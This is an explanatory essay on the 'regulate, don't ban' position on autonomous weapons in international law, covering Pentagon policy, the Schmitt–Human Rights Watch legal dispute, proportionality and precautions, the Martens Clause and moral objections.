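# The "regulate, don't ban" position on autonomous weapons in international law

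## What does "regulate, don't ban" propose?

"Regulate, don't ban" is one of the two main positions in the international debate over autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human. Its supporters are mostly lawyers who specialise in the laws of war, some of them former government officials. They think states should govern these weapons through the law that already applies to every weapon, with the help of testing, guidance and shared standards. They oppose a preemptive ban, a treaty forbidding a type of weapon before it is in general use. A coalition of non-governmental organisations centred on Human Rights Watch began campaigning for such a ban in 2012 and 2013.

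The label covers more than one proposal. Some supporters see no need for any new rules, while others expect an eventual treaty.

### The weapons and the law

Most of the debate starts from the US Defense Department's November 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by a human operator. Only targeting counts, so a drone that takes off, flies and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person must decide to fire. Landmines would fit the wording, since nobody pulls a trigger, but *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) sets them aside. A footstep merely triggers a mine, and the paper is about machines built to select among possible targets.

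Weapons differ in how much of the targeting they leave to people. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person picks the target and the machine carries out the attack, as when a fire-and-forget missile steers itself to its target. A human-supervised weapon picks targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The American Patriot and Phalanx systems work this way against incoming missiles, which can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. A fully autonomous weapon picks targets without a supervisor, as Israel's Harpy already does. Harpy searches for enemy radar emitters and destroys them, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof explained in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015). The commander who launches it knows the area, the time limit and the kind of target, but not which radar it will hit. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon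 covers both Patriot and Harpy, because both select their own targets.

The boundaries between levels of human control are not always clear. Crootof noted that South Korea's border sentry robot reportedly has a mode in which it can fire without consulting its operators, but they run it in a mode that consults them first. Conversely, an operator may have a formal veto but too little time or no independent information to use it effectively. This makes it difficult to draft rules that either permit or forbid such weapons.

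International humanitarian law (IHL), which military lawyers more often call the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, including in the choice of weapon. An Article 36 review is the legal check of a new weapon required by Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined that protocol, but Anderson and colleagues point out that both have long run similar reviews.

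### How the dispute began

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an advocacy group, called for a prohibition as early as 2010. By April 2012, Anderson and Waxman (2012) had made the opposing case in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, calling prohibitory treaties "unworkable as well as ethically questionable". Both were law professors, Kenneth Anderson at American University in Washington and Matthew Waxman at Columbia. Waxman had earlier worked at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council.

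The argument became public that November. On the 19th, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. Its initial evaluation was that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to comply with IHL, and it called for a treaty against them. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which assumed that growing automation was a legitimate aim and set conditions for it. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, compared the two sides to ships passing in the night, because the Pentagon was addressing current research and development while Human Rights Watch was relying in good part on long-run predictions.

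In February 2013 Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, denied that autonomy alone makes a weapon illegal in a response to Human Rights Watch subtitled *A Reply to the Critics*. On 9 April Anderson and Waxman expanded their earlier objection into a full programme in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Later that month the non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

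The campaign wanted to do more than keep such weapons off the battlefield. Its launch statement, which Anderson and Waxman quoted in their Lawfare post *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called for urgent action to "preemptively ban lethal robot weapons" able to select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* had already called for a ban on the "development, production, and use" of fully autonomous weapons and for reviews of "technologies and components that could lead to" them. It defined fully autonomous weapons broadly, including both those with no human supervisor and those whose supervisor had so little scope to intervene that the supervision meant nothing in practice.

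The lawyers objected largely because the proposed ban covered development. Unlike a ban on use, a ban on development would end the research before anyone could learn whether machines might spare civilians better than soldiers do. Anderson and Waxman wrote that proponents of such a ban "must acknowledge and bear responsibility for this risk".

### Anderson and Waxman's programme

In the Lawfare post, Anderson and Waxman said they agreed "entirely" that states should regulate autonomous weapons, and that the disagreement was over how. They addressed their plan to the US government, and it starts with domestic measures before moving to international ones.

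The United States would first assert that IHL and Article 36 reviews apply to everyone who builds automated weapons, and that systems that select and engage targets on their own need special scrutiny. It would also admit that such systems raise new problems for reviewers, and invite other states to compare methods.

Legal review would start at the research stage, with lawyers working alongside engineers and commanders while the design can still change. Once engineers have fixed the hardware and software, and a government has spent heavily on both, a lawyer who finds a fault is under pressure to excuse it, and review can become "a matter of justification at the back end". Lawyers, engineers and commanders would have to settle, for instance, what confidence threshold a machine must meet in identifying a target as lawful before it may fire. This threshold could differ from one mission to the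 next. The first generation of weapons could avoid the hardest judgments through blunt rules. For example, designers might bar a weapon from firing when it detects any person within a set distance of the target.

The government would then publish its standards, perhaps through directives from the defense secretary, and afterwards periodically explain the legal reasoning behind its decisions to develop or field a weapon. The precedent Anderson and Waxman had in mind was the United States declaring its own policies on landmines and cluster munitions while staying outside the treaties that ban them. Because test results reveal what a weapon can do, Anderson and Waxman would withhold most of them from the public but share them with military allies, so that NATO members and the technologically advanced Asian allies could work towards common standards.

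Beyond the alliance, the two authors wanted an expert process modelled on the *Tallinn Manual*, in which an international group of lawyers, commissioned by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Such a manual is not binding, but it can show where experts agree on what the law requires and expose disagreements that states have to resolve. Finally, the authors suggested, more speculatively by their own description, that the standards the United States applies to its own weapons might become the basis for a common system of export controls.

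Anderson and Waxman opposed doing nothing just as firmly. They called the "wait and see" view "shortsighted and faulty" because engineers were already making design choices that would be hard to reverse, and opinion abroad would harden in the meantime. They also rejected a world with few or no constraints, out of concern about rivals. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy", they wrote, but a lawful weapon for the most difficult surroundings is hard to build. They expected that someone, perhaps in China or Russia, would soon sell a machine that shoots at anyone firing a gun, without regard for bystanders. Widely shared norms would make selling it more damaging diplomatically.

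The plan's obvious weakness is that defence ministries do not like to talk openly. Its authors conceded this and admitted that the proposal "risks papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties", but argued that Washington gains more from shaping the standards than it loses by explaining them. That is an argument for openness, but it may not persuade a ministry.

### The three-tier process

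In 2014 Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, joined the programme as its third author. Anderson and colleagues also gave it a more formal structure, dividing the work among three levels that they wanted to advance in parallel.

The top level of the proposal is an international instrument, which Anderson and colleagues insisted should be neither a ban nor a moratorium. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, had proposed a moratorium in 2013, urging states to halt the testing, production and use of these weapons until they agreed on a framework. At a minimum, the instrument would confirm that IHL governs autonomous weapons, that they are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them. It could go much further, for example by specifying what commanders must know and ask before they field such a weapon, or by requiring a "kill switch",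 a self-neutralising mechanism, or a minimum standard for sensors. Anderson and colleagues were open to a new treaty or a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty, run by consensus, under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. They thought the best form might be a manual like the Tallinn Manual, but with states more directly involved.

The middle tier consists of national rules on the same two subjects, the duties of commanders and the design of weapons. Much of the detail would stay secret, but states would publish their general policies. The lowest tier covers arms manufacturers and armed forces. Manufacturers need to know which systems they should not build. Armed forces need operating procedures, rules of engagement and, with the manufacturers, methods of testing. Anderson and colleagues wanted both groups to join the higher-level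 discussions because they are often the only ones who understand the technical choices.

Timing matters more than legal form in this scheme. The authors wanted states to converge through informal talks while systems were under development, and then codify the result. They argued that formal negotiations that begin too early "tend to lock states into rigid political positions".

Even so, the emphasis changed. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called it misguided to seek a treaty "regulating or prohibiting" autonomous weapons. A year later, with Reisner, they wrote that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually", and by 2017 that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime". They continued to advise leaving a treaty until later.

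### What the Pentagon requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the existing policy closest to this programme. The 2012 version required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also required operator training and rigorous testing, including tests for unexpected behaviour in complex environments. Senior officials had to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, except for certain classes such as supervised defences against missile attack. The directive did not bind other countries, and the department could change it at any time.

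In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense replaced the 2012 version of its policy with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the requirement for appropriate human judgment. According to the department's own summary, those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. A weapon must have demonstrated its performance and reliability under realistic conditions. Systems that use artificial intelligence must also conform to the department's ethical principles for AI.

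Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a new working group to oversee the process, but put no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) likewise found that the department had not changed the policy radically. This shared assessment is probably right, since Breaking Defense's sources welcomed the revision while Human Rights Watch, a leading critic, considers the policy inadequate. The definition now refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator", but this change is smaller than it looks, because the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic interprets the new term as meaning a person.

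The 2023 text was still the policy in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and its central phrase about human judgment still lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, made a similar complaint about the term "autonomous weapons" itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into statute. The draft would require that a human be able to supervise the weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The committee also called to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was assuming that the military will field more of it.

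A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior-level review set up in 2012. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official replied that he could not comment on individual systems. That reply is technically compatible with what Anderson and Waxman asked for, which was openness about procedures and standards more than about particular weapons. But it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the review has ever approved or stopped a weapon.

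### Three views under one label

Supporters of regulation agree in rejecting a general ban. They disagree about what, if anything, states should add to the law they have.

Some think existing law is enough. Anderson and Waxman attribute this view to military lawyers at the Pentagon and in other defence ministries, who would rather start by asking what is wrong with the status quo and where legal review has failed. Schmitt's view is closest to theirs. In another 2013 article, written with the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, he maintained that "autonomous weapon systems are not unlawful per se", meaning that they are not the kind of weapon that is illegal whatever the target. This is a claim about current law, and a person could accept it and still want more guidance.

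In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called existing legal norms "sufficiently robust", which sounds like the Pentagon lawyers' position. But they also proposed shared standards and expert manuals, which places them among those who think existing law needs non-binding guidance. On this view, the law supplies general principles, which are not specific enough for engineers to build to. According to their New Republic article *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, the British government responded to the campaign in a similar way, saying that existing law was already a strong framework and that responsible states should develop common standards within it.

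Crootof's position is harder to classify. She wrote that the crucial question about autonomous weapons is "how best to regulate their use", and she listed conditions under which commanders should generally not authorise them, such as on unsupervised long-range missions or in unknown territory. She did not say there whether a treaty should impose these limits.

The remaining view is that states need binding limits but no general ban. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman partly share this view, since a treaty requiring a kill switch would bind its parties, but they would postpone such a treaty until practice had settled. The Senate draft would set such limits in domestic law. The diplomatic equivalent is the two-tier approach, a proposed instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. A government can support this approach and oppose a general ban while rejecting Anderson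 and Waxman's 2013 advice to let informal processes take the lead over treaties, whether those treaties ban the weapons or regulate them.

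## Are autonomous weapons already lawful under the laws of war?

Autonomous weapons are probably lawful as a class under current law, although many uses of them would be illegal. The case for regulation depends on this, because there is little point in regulating the use of a weapon that is illegal whatever the target. Human Rights Watch disputed the legality of autonomous weapons in November 2012, and Michael Schmitt defended it three months later.

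### The charge and the reply

Much of Human Rights Watch's legal argument in *Losing Humanity* concerned distinction. In many recent wars fighters wear no uniform, and attackers can identify them only by what they do. That often means judging a person's intentions. The organisation thought a machine could not do this, and that enemies could fool it by concealing weapons or exploiting the limits of its sensors.

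On proportionality, it argued that the test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that no programmer could reproduce the human psychology involved. It also argued that the weapons would fail a requirement of military necessity and might contravene the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under principles of humanity and public conscience in cases no treaty covers. *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012), Human Rights Watch's press release for the report, said the weapons would inherently lack human qualities that act as a check on killing civilians.

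Schmitt (2013) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that if these weapons could not meet the legal standards, customary law (the unwritten rules that bind all states) would already forbid them without a treaty. That is true, but a treaty can still be useful when states disagree about what custom forbids. Human Rights Watch argued in *Heed the Call* (2018), its report on the Martens Clause, that more specific law can remove doubts about whether a weapon is legal.

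Schmitt's main complaint was that Human Rights Watch had confused whether a weapon is unlawful per se with whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful per se, even when used against enemy troops. A rifle is lawful, but a soldier who shoots a civilian with it has used it unlawfully. Schmitt gave military necessity little attention because he regards it as a principle underlying the whole body of law rather than a separate test. For example, an attack that harms civilians for no military gain already violates proportionality.

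### Rules about the weapon itself

Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I forbids weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering, such as a warhead filled with glass that X-rays cannot detect. The rule concerns a weapon's effect on its victims, not how it selects them, so autonomy has little to do with it. An autonomous vehicle carrying an illegal warhead would be as illegal as a piloted aircraft carrying the same one.

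The rule against indiscriminate weapons matters more. Article 51(4)(b) covers weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. (Anderson and Waxman cite it as "Article 54(b)(4)", which does not exist. Article 54 protects food, water and other things that civilians need to survive.)

Schmitt's example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Scuds were too inaccurate to hit military objectives inside a city reliably, so launching them towards cities was illegal. But Iraq could lawfully have fired the same missile at troops in open desert, and some Scuds did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. Because the Scud had lawful uses, it was not unlawful per se.

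He applied the same reasoning to a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier at all. Armed forces could lawfully use it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or launch it from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes, because no civilians would be there for it to mistake for combatants. Using it on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be illegal.

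This is persuasive, but it still limits what designers can build. Schmitt judges a weapon by its intended use, so nobody can defend an anti-personnel robot built for city fighting on the grounds that it would be harmless in an empty desert. If it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, it is unlawful per se. A machine built for the desert also has to stay there, whether through limited range, programmed boundaries or a time limit. The standard rises as weapons improve. In Schmitt's view, many of the unguided bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today. A crude autonomous weapon that passes now could fail later for the same reason.

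A related rule, Article 51(4)(c), forbids weapons whose effects an attacker cannot control. The standard example is a contagious disease. An autonomous system could also break this rule, for instance by using malware to attack computer networks that soldiers and civilians share, if the malware is likely to spread through the civilian part.

Schmitt also thought Human Rights Watch was demanding more of machines than of existing weapons. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and nobody has concluded that this makes the weapons used against them indiscriminate. Pilots routinely fire missiles at aircraft beyond visual range, where they cannot interpret anyone's behaviour.

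### Doubt about the target

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Schmitt thinks this presumption applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances.

Engineers would have to express doubt about a target's status in numbers. In Schmitt's sketch, the machine assigns values to what its sensors detect. It lowers the probability that a target is a combatant if the target appears to be a child, and raises it if the target is carrying or firing a weapon. People decide how much doubt should stop the machine from firing, and this threshold has to vary because an attacker may accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. Schmitt called such algorithms "theoretically achievable" but conceded that building one that measured doubt precisely and took proper account of the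 situation would be "highly challenging".

Nathan Wood, who works on military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argued in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) that in wars between regular armies, distinguishing targets is often a matter of object recognition, such as telling whether a radar signature belongs to a tank. Some anti-tank weapons could mistake farm or construction machinery for armoured vehicles, but commanders can predict such mistakes and avoid using the weapons where they are likely.

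In civil wars, where fighters may look like everyone else, Wood would have the machine hold fire until someone joins the fighting, for example by pointing a weapon at friendly troops. This rule would err on the side of not shooting, since it would spare a lookout with a telephone or a person burying a bomb, both of whom can be lawful targets. But the machine would still have to determine whom an armed person was aiming at, in places where civilians may carry guns for their own protection.

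Wood also answered critics who say machines cannot recognise surrender. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, such as by raising their hands or showing a white flag, so an attacker does not have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Wounded soldiers are a harder case. An attacker must spare anyone he should recognise as incapacitated, given the information reasonably available to him, so an infantryman clearing a trench has to notice more than a pilot flying overhead.

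Applying this to machines is uncomfortable, because a weapon with poor sensors would have to detect less than one with good sensors. Other rules limit the problem. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and they may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood infers from the second rule that an autonomous weapon needs at least a minimal ability to recognise incapacitated people, unless commanders use it only in ways that avoid the issue, such as single strikes.

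### Proportionality and the tank example

To judge proportionality, an attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Machines could plausibly estimate the harm. Armed forces already use a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which accounts for a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. But the procedure only predicts casualties. A commander decides whether they would be excessive, and higher predictions require a more senior commander.

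Military advantage is harder to estimate, because it depends on the state of the war. Destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to assess this robustly. He proposed that people weigh military advantage against civilian harm beforehand. They would set a maximum level of civilian harm for a type of target, such as a tank, and the machine would adjust that maximum according to rules they had approved.

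Schmitt gave no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a commander and a legal adviser decide that destroying a lone tank justifies at most 1 expected civilian death. They raise the limit to 2 per tank for groups of four or more, because each tank is more dangerous in a group. They halve the limit if the tanks are moving away from the front. The machine then finds a tank beside a farmhouse. It estimates a 40% chance that a family of four is inside and assumes a strike would kill them all. The expected toll is 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 deaths.

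| What the machine finds | Limit per tank | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone tank, advancing | 1 | 1.6 | Holds fire |
| One of four tanks, advancing | 2 | 1.6 | May fire |
| One of four tanks, retreating | 1 | 1.6 | Holds fire |

People made all the value judgments in this example when they chose the limits, the size of a group and the discount for a retreat. But the machine still has to establish the facts. It must recognise the vehicle as a tank, count the tanks around it, work out which way they are going and estimate who is in the house. If it estimated a 60% chance that the family was at home, the expected toll would be 2.4, and it would have to hold fire in all three cases.

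The people who approved a limit of 2 expected deaths per tank might also never have considered whether the whole raid was worth the total. If each of the four advancing tanks stood beside a farmhouse like this one, the machine could attack all four, with 6.4 expected deaths.

As safeguards, Schmitt wanted the basic limit to be very conservative and operators to be able to change it as the war developed. Anderson and Waxman described another design, in which the machine fires on its own when the expected harm is low but needs authorisation above a certain level. A person would then decide the farmhouse case, unless the enemy had jammed the communications link.

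Human Rights Watch objects that nobody can settle these judgments in advance. *Heed the Call* argues that a battlefield can produce infinitely many situations, and that the legal standard, what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, involves ethical as well as legal judgment. In the tank example, the farmhouse might have become a field hospital since the machine set out, or the enemy might have agreed to a ceasefire. Schmitt answers that soldiers also meet unexpected situations, and that the law requires them to be reasonable, not perfect.

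This is a good answer to the objection that a machine must foresee everything, but it is less convincing when something happens that nobody planned for. A soldier may realise that the plan no longer makes sense, while the machine will go on applying its limits. The objection therefore gets stronger the longer a weapon operates after the last human decision. It is weak against a twenty-minute attack on a known tank column, but close to decisive against a machine's week-long search for tanks across a populated region.

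The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because attackers have a duty to exercise discretion in warfare. If that duty applies anew to each attack, relying on a preset limit would breach it, even if the limit were accurate. Additional Protocol I does not state such a duty in those words, but Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, and they cannot recall a machine that is out of contact.

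### Choosing the least harmful weapon

In Schmitt's account, the strongest restraint on autonomous weapons is the duty to take precautions in attack, which he noted *Losing Humanity* had not examined. Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets. If a surveillance drone could feasibly narrow down the enemy's position first, for example, a commander could not send in an autonomous weapon without using one. Nor may a commander use an autonomous weapon if another feasible weapon would likely cause less civilian harm without sacrificing military advantage.

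This is much stricter than simply saying that autonomous weapons are lawful. But it depends on what is "feasible", meaning practically possible in light of both humanitarian and military considerations. Schmitt would not require a commander to choose a human-controlled weapon that was less likely to succeed or that put its operator at significant risk. Since protecting operators is one of the main reasons to buy autonomous weapons, this exception could apply in many important cases. Schmitt admitted that the rule has a "fair degree of elasticity".

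The same duty can also require a commander to use an autonomous weapon. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander must use the drone unless there is an overriding military reason not to, such as needing the drone for another mission.

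A natural objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood replies that only people can carry out attacks, and that in both cases the commander is attacking the headquarters, while the drone executes a process, as a guided missile does. This reply works only if the whole deployment counts as one attack. If each shot is a separate attack, the drone is attacking civilians one at a time, and the commander knew that it would. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle whether a deployment is one attack or several.

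Wood's conclusions also apply only to weapons whose behaviour commanders can predict reasonably well. He accepts that less predictable systems would have fewer lawful uses, and sets aside an argument by other scholars about weapons that become unpredictable because they keep learning.

### What Article 36 reviews leave out

To keep illegal weapons out of arsenals, existing law must rely heavily on Article 36 reviews. Schmitt's description of these reviews is not reassuring, because they consider a weapon's expected use only in the abstract. US Air Force lawyers, for example, check whether any specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether an attacker can direct it at a specific military objective. Reviews generally leave out proportionality and precautions, since these depend on the circumstances of each attack. Schmitt therefore doubted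 that reviews would impede the development of autonomous weapons as a class.

Leaving proportionality out of the review makes sense for a rifle, because the soldier weighs the harm when he uses it. In the tank example, part of the weighing happens before launch, and the software contains the result. A reviewer who ignored proportionality would never examine the limits of 1 and 2 deaths, or ask how accurate the 40% estimate was likely to be. Article 36 is broad enough to allow a fuller review, since it covers whether international law would prohibit using the weapon "in some or all circumstances". Anderson and Waxman's programme, in which lawyers help engineers set such thresholds, would address much of what the narrower review misses, but states have no clear obligation to adopt it.

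States that have joined the protocol must begin their reviews at the research stage. According to Schmitt, other states, including the United States, only have to review a weapon before they use it. US policy is stricter for autonomous weapons, requiring one legal review before formal development and another before fielding. Reviews sometimes block weapons. Anderson and Waxman write that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and have reportedly rejected some cyber technologies more recently.

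It is hard to know how many states carry out reviews, because Article 36 does not require them to publish the results or even to report that they have a review procedure. Few of the protocol's more than 170 parties are publicly known to have a standing procedure. The reviewers normally work for the government that wants the weapon.

### The Martens Clause

The remaining legal argument for a ban rests on the Martens Clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it in 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies, and states have since included versions of it in many treaties. In cases no treaty covers, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

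Schmitt interpreted the Martens Clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law. He argued that few gaps remain because states have adopted so many treaties on weapons since 1899 and so many customary rules have emerged. He thought it exceptionally unlikely that a future weapon would comply with all of these rules and still be illegal under the clause.

Human Rights Watch replied that existing law covers fully autonomous weapons "only in general terms". It argued that the Martens Clause applies because no treaty deals with these weapons specifically and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined them. The dispute is therefore about whether general rules are enough for a treaty to cover a case. If they are, the clause has almost no role in weapons law, since the rules of distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon. That is hard to reconcile with the International Court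 of Justice's description of the clause as an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. But if only specific rules count, the clause applies to almost every new weapon, which seems too broad.

Even if the clause applies, lawyers disagree about its effect. Some think it merely reminds states that customary law still binds them when treaties are silent. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. Others treat humanity and conscience as independent legal standards, so a weapon that violated either would be unlawful in itself. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using them as guidance for interpreting unclear rules. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross acknowledged that the debate was unresolved.

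Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons fail both standards because machines lack the compassion and judgment that humane treatment requires, and because the public opposes such weapons. Its evidence on public opinion included a 2013 survey in which 55% of Americans, and 73% of active-duty military personnel, opposed the trend towards using them. A 55% majority in one country is a weak basis for a rule of international law, and Human Rights Watch accepted that polls alone are not a sufficient measure of conscience, partly because the wording of questions affects the answers. It also relied on statements by experts and governments.

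The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for the argument that autonomous weapons are already unlawful on grounds of humanity and conscience, but it suggests that banning them would take a new treaty. In the 1990s, opponents of blinding lasers called them inhumane and abhorrent to the conscience of humanity. These appeals helped to produce a 1995 protocol banning the lasers, but states still had to negotiate it.

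In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor O'Connell describes a deeper disagreement between people who would reinterpret or modify legal norms that hinder the development of new weapons and people who hold that legal principles derive from fundamental moral ones and cannot be revised this way. Schmitt instead sees IHL as a balance that states have struck between humanitarian concerns and military necessity, through treaties and their own practice. In his view, states could change that balance and ban autonomous weapons, but until they do, a moral objection alone does not make such a weapon illegal.

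## Is it wrong to let a machine decide to kill, and who answers for its errors?

Critics of autonomous weapons raise three moral objections that would remain even if machines followed IHL as well as soldiers do. They argue that a machine cannot respect the people it kills, that there may be nobody to punish when it kills the wrong people, and that leaders may start more wars if machines do the fighting. None of these objections is strong enough to rule out every autonomous weapon. Supporters of regulation also make a moral argument, that machines might kill fewer civilians, but they have not shown this.

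The most developed recent exchange in this dispute appeared in the Harvard National Security Journal. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen and adviser to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, argued in 2023 that combat with machines would eventually be more humane than combat with soldiers. The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic replied in 2024, as did the legal scholar Marta Bo, and Heller answered all three in 2025. Schwarz and Renic belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an early supporter of a ban.

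### Dignity and delegation

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes the dignity argument most fully. It judges a killing by the process behind it as well as by the result. To respect a person's dignity, whoever kills must understand what a life is worth and what its loss means, and a machine understands neither. Nor can it feel the compassion that makes most people reluctant to kill. The machine also works from data, so its developers have reduced its victims to data points long before it is used against them. Human Rights Watch thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone could build a weapon that makes no errors, but it would still object to such a weapon.

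This argument is about people as targets. It has little to say against a Phalanx gun shooting down a missile.

Anderson and Waxman admitted that the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill is hard to answer because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not accept". Their own principle is that any weapon that selects and fires at targets must be able to comply with the laws of war, whether a person or a machine makes the choice. They argued that consistent behaviour to a specified standard matters morally, and that whether the "package" is human or mechanical is secondary. They expected people who had grown used to driverless cars and robot surgeons to want similar technology in weapons, and perhaps to find it objectionable not to use it.

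The analogy with surgical robots and driverless cars is weak. A surgical robot is there to help the patient, and a driverless car kills only when something has gone wrong, but an autonomous weapon kills when it works as intended. Someone could trust machines with surgery and driving and still object to letting them choose whom to kill.

A better reply is that ordinary warfare often fails the dignity test too. An artillery crew shelling a map reference knows nothing about the individuals it kills. Heller's example was "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at an area without knowing who is in it. Schwarz and Renic answered that such a soldier still understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for doing so. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can do both as well. The disagreement is about how close the human decision has to be to the death.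 Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know is "really the same" as deciding in the moment. They are probably right, but the difference from an artillery barrage is small when a weapon attacks one trench within the hour. Like the legal objection to preset limits, the dignity argument gets stronger the longer the weapon operates on its own.

Heller also argues that the dignity objection could lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers attacking a village would kill ten civilians and machines would kill six, anyone who holds the objection without exception must accept four more deaths so that a human makes the decision. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller calls this position "ethically problematic". He does not object to critics who only predict that machines will never do better than soldiers, because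 they could change their minds if the prediction failed. He says he would change his own mind too, and "happily become a card-carrying member" of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, if machines cannot learn to comply with IHL better than people.

Schwarz and Renic do not say how many lives autonomous weapons would have to save to change their minds. They doubt that anyone can determine the harms and benefits so neatly, and they think the weapons would fail even if judged by their results. Their position is coherent, but most people would probably accept the weapons if they saved enough lives. For those people, the dignity objection is one consideration among others, and they need to know how the machines would perform.

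The debate over compassion is also partly about results. Human Rights Watch argues that people's resistance to killing protects lives beyond what the law requires. Schmitt replied that emotions also "unleash the basest of instincts", and pointed to Rwanda, the Balkans, Darfur and Afghanistan. Heller adds that sparing people whom the law allows soldiers to kill can have unintended consequences that make a war less humane. Neither reply addresses the warning in *Losing Humanity* that dictators could use machines against their own people without fear that the troops would change sides. Even if soldiers are no kinder than machines on average, a ruler who needs thousands of soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.

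### Would machines spare more civilians?

Anderson and Waxman hoped that machines would avoid the mistakes soldiers make out of fear, panic or vengeance. A machine is also easier to replace than a soldier, so it has less need to shoot first to protect itself. Schmitt suggested that autonomous systems might have better sensors than crewed ones, or carry non-lethal weapons that crewed ones lack.

He supported this with two cases of human error. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving to attack, though the ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing. Official investigators thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, as the crew fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern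 Iraq. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters after a close visual pass, and the crew of a surveillance aircraft monitoring the area had also made errors.

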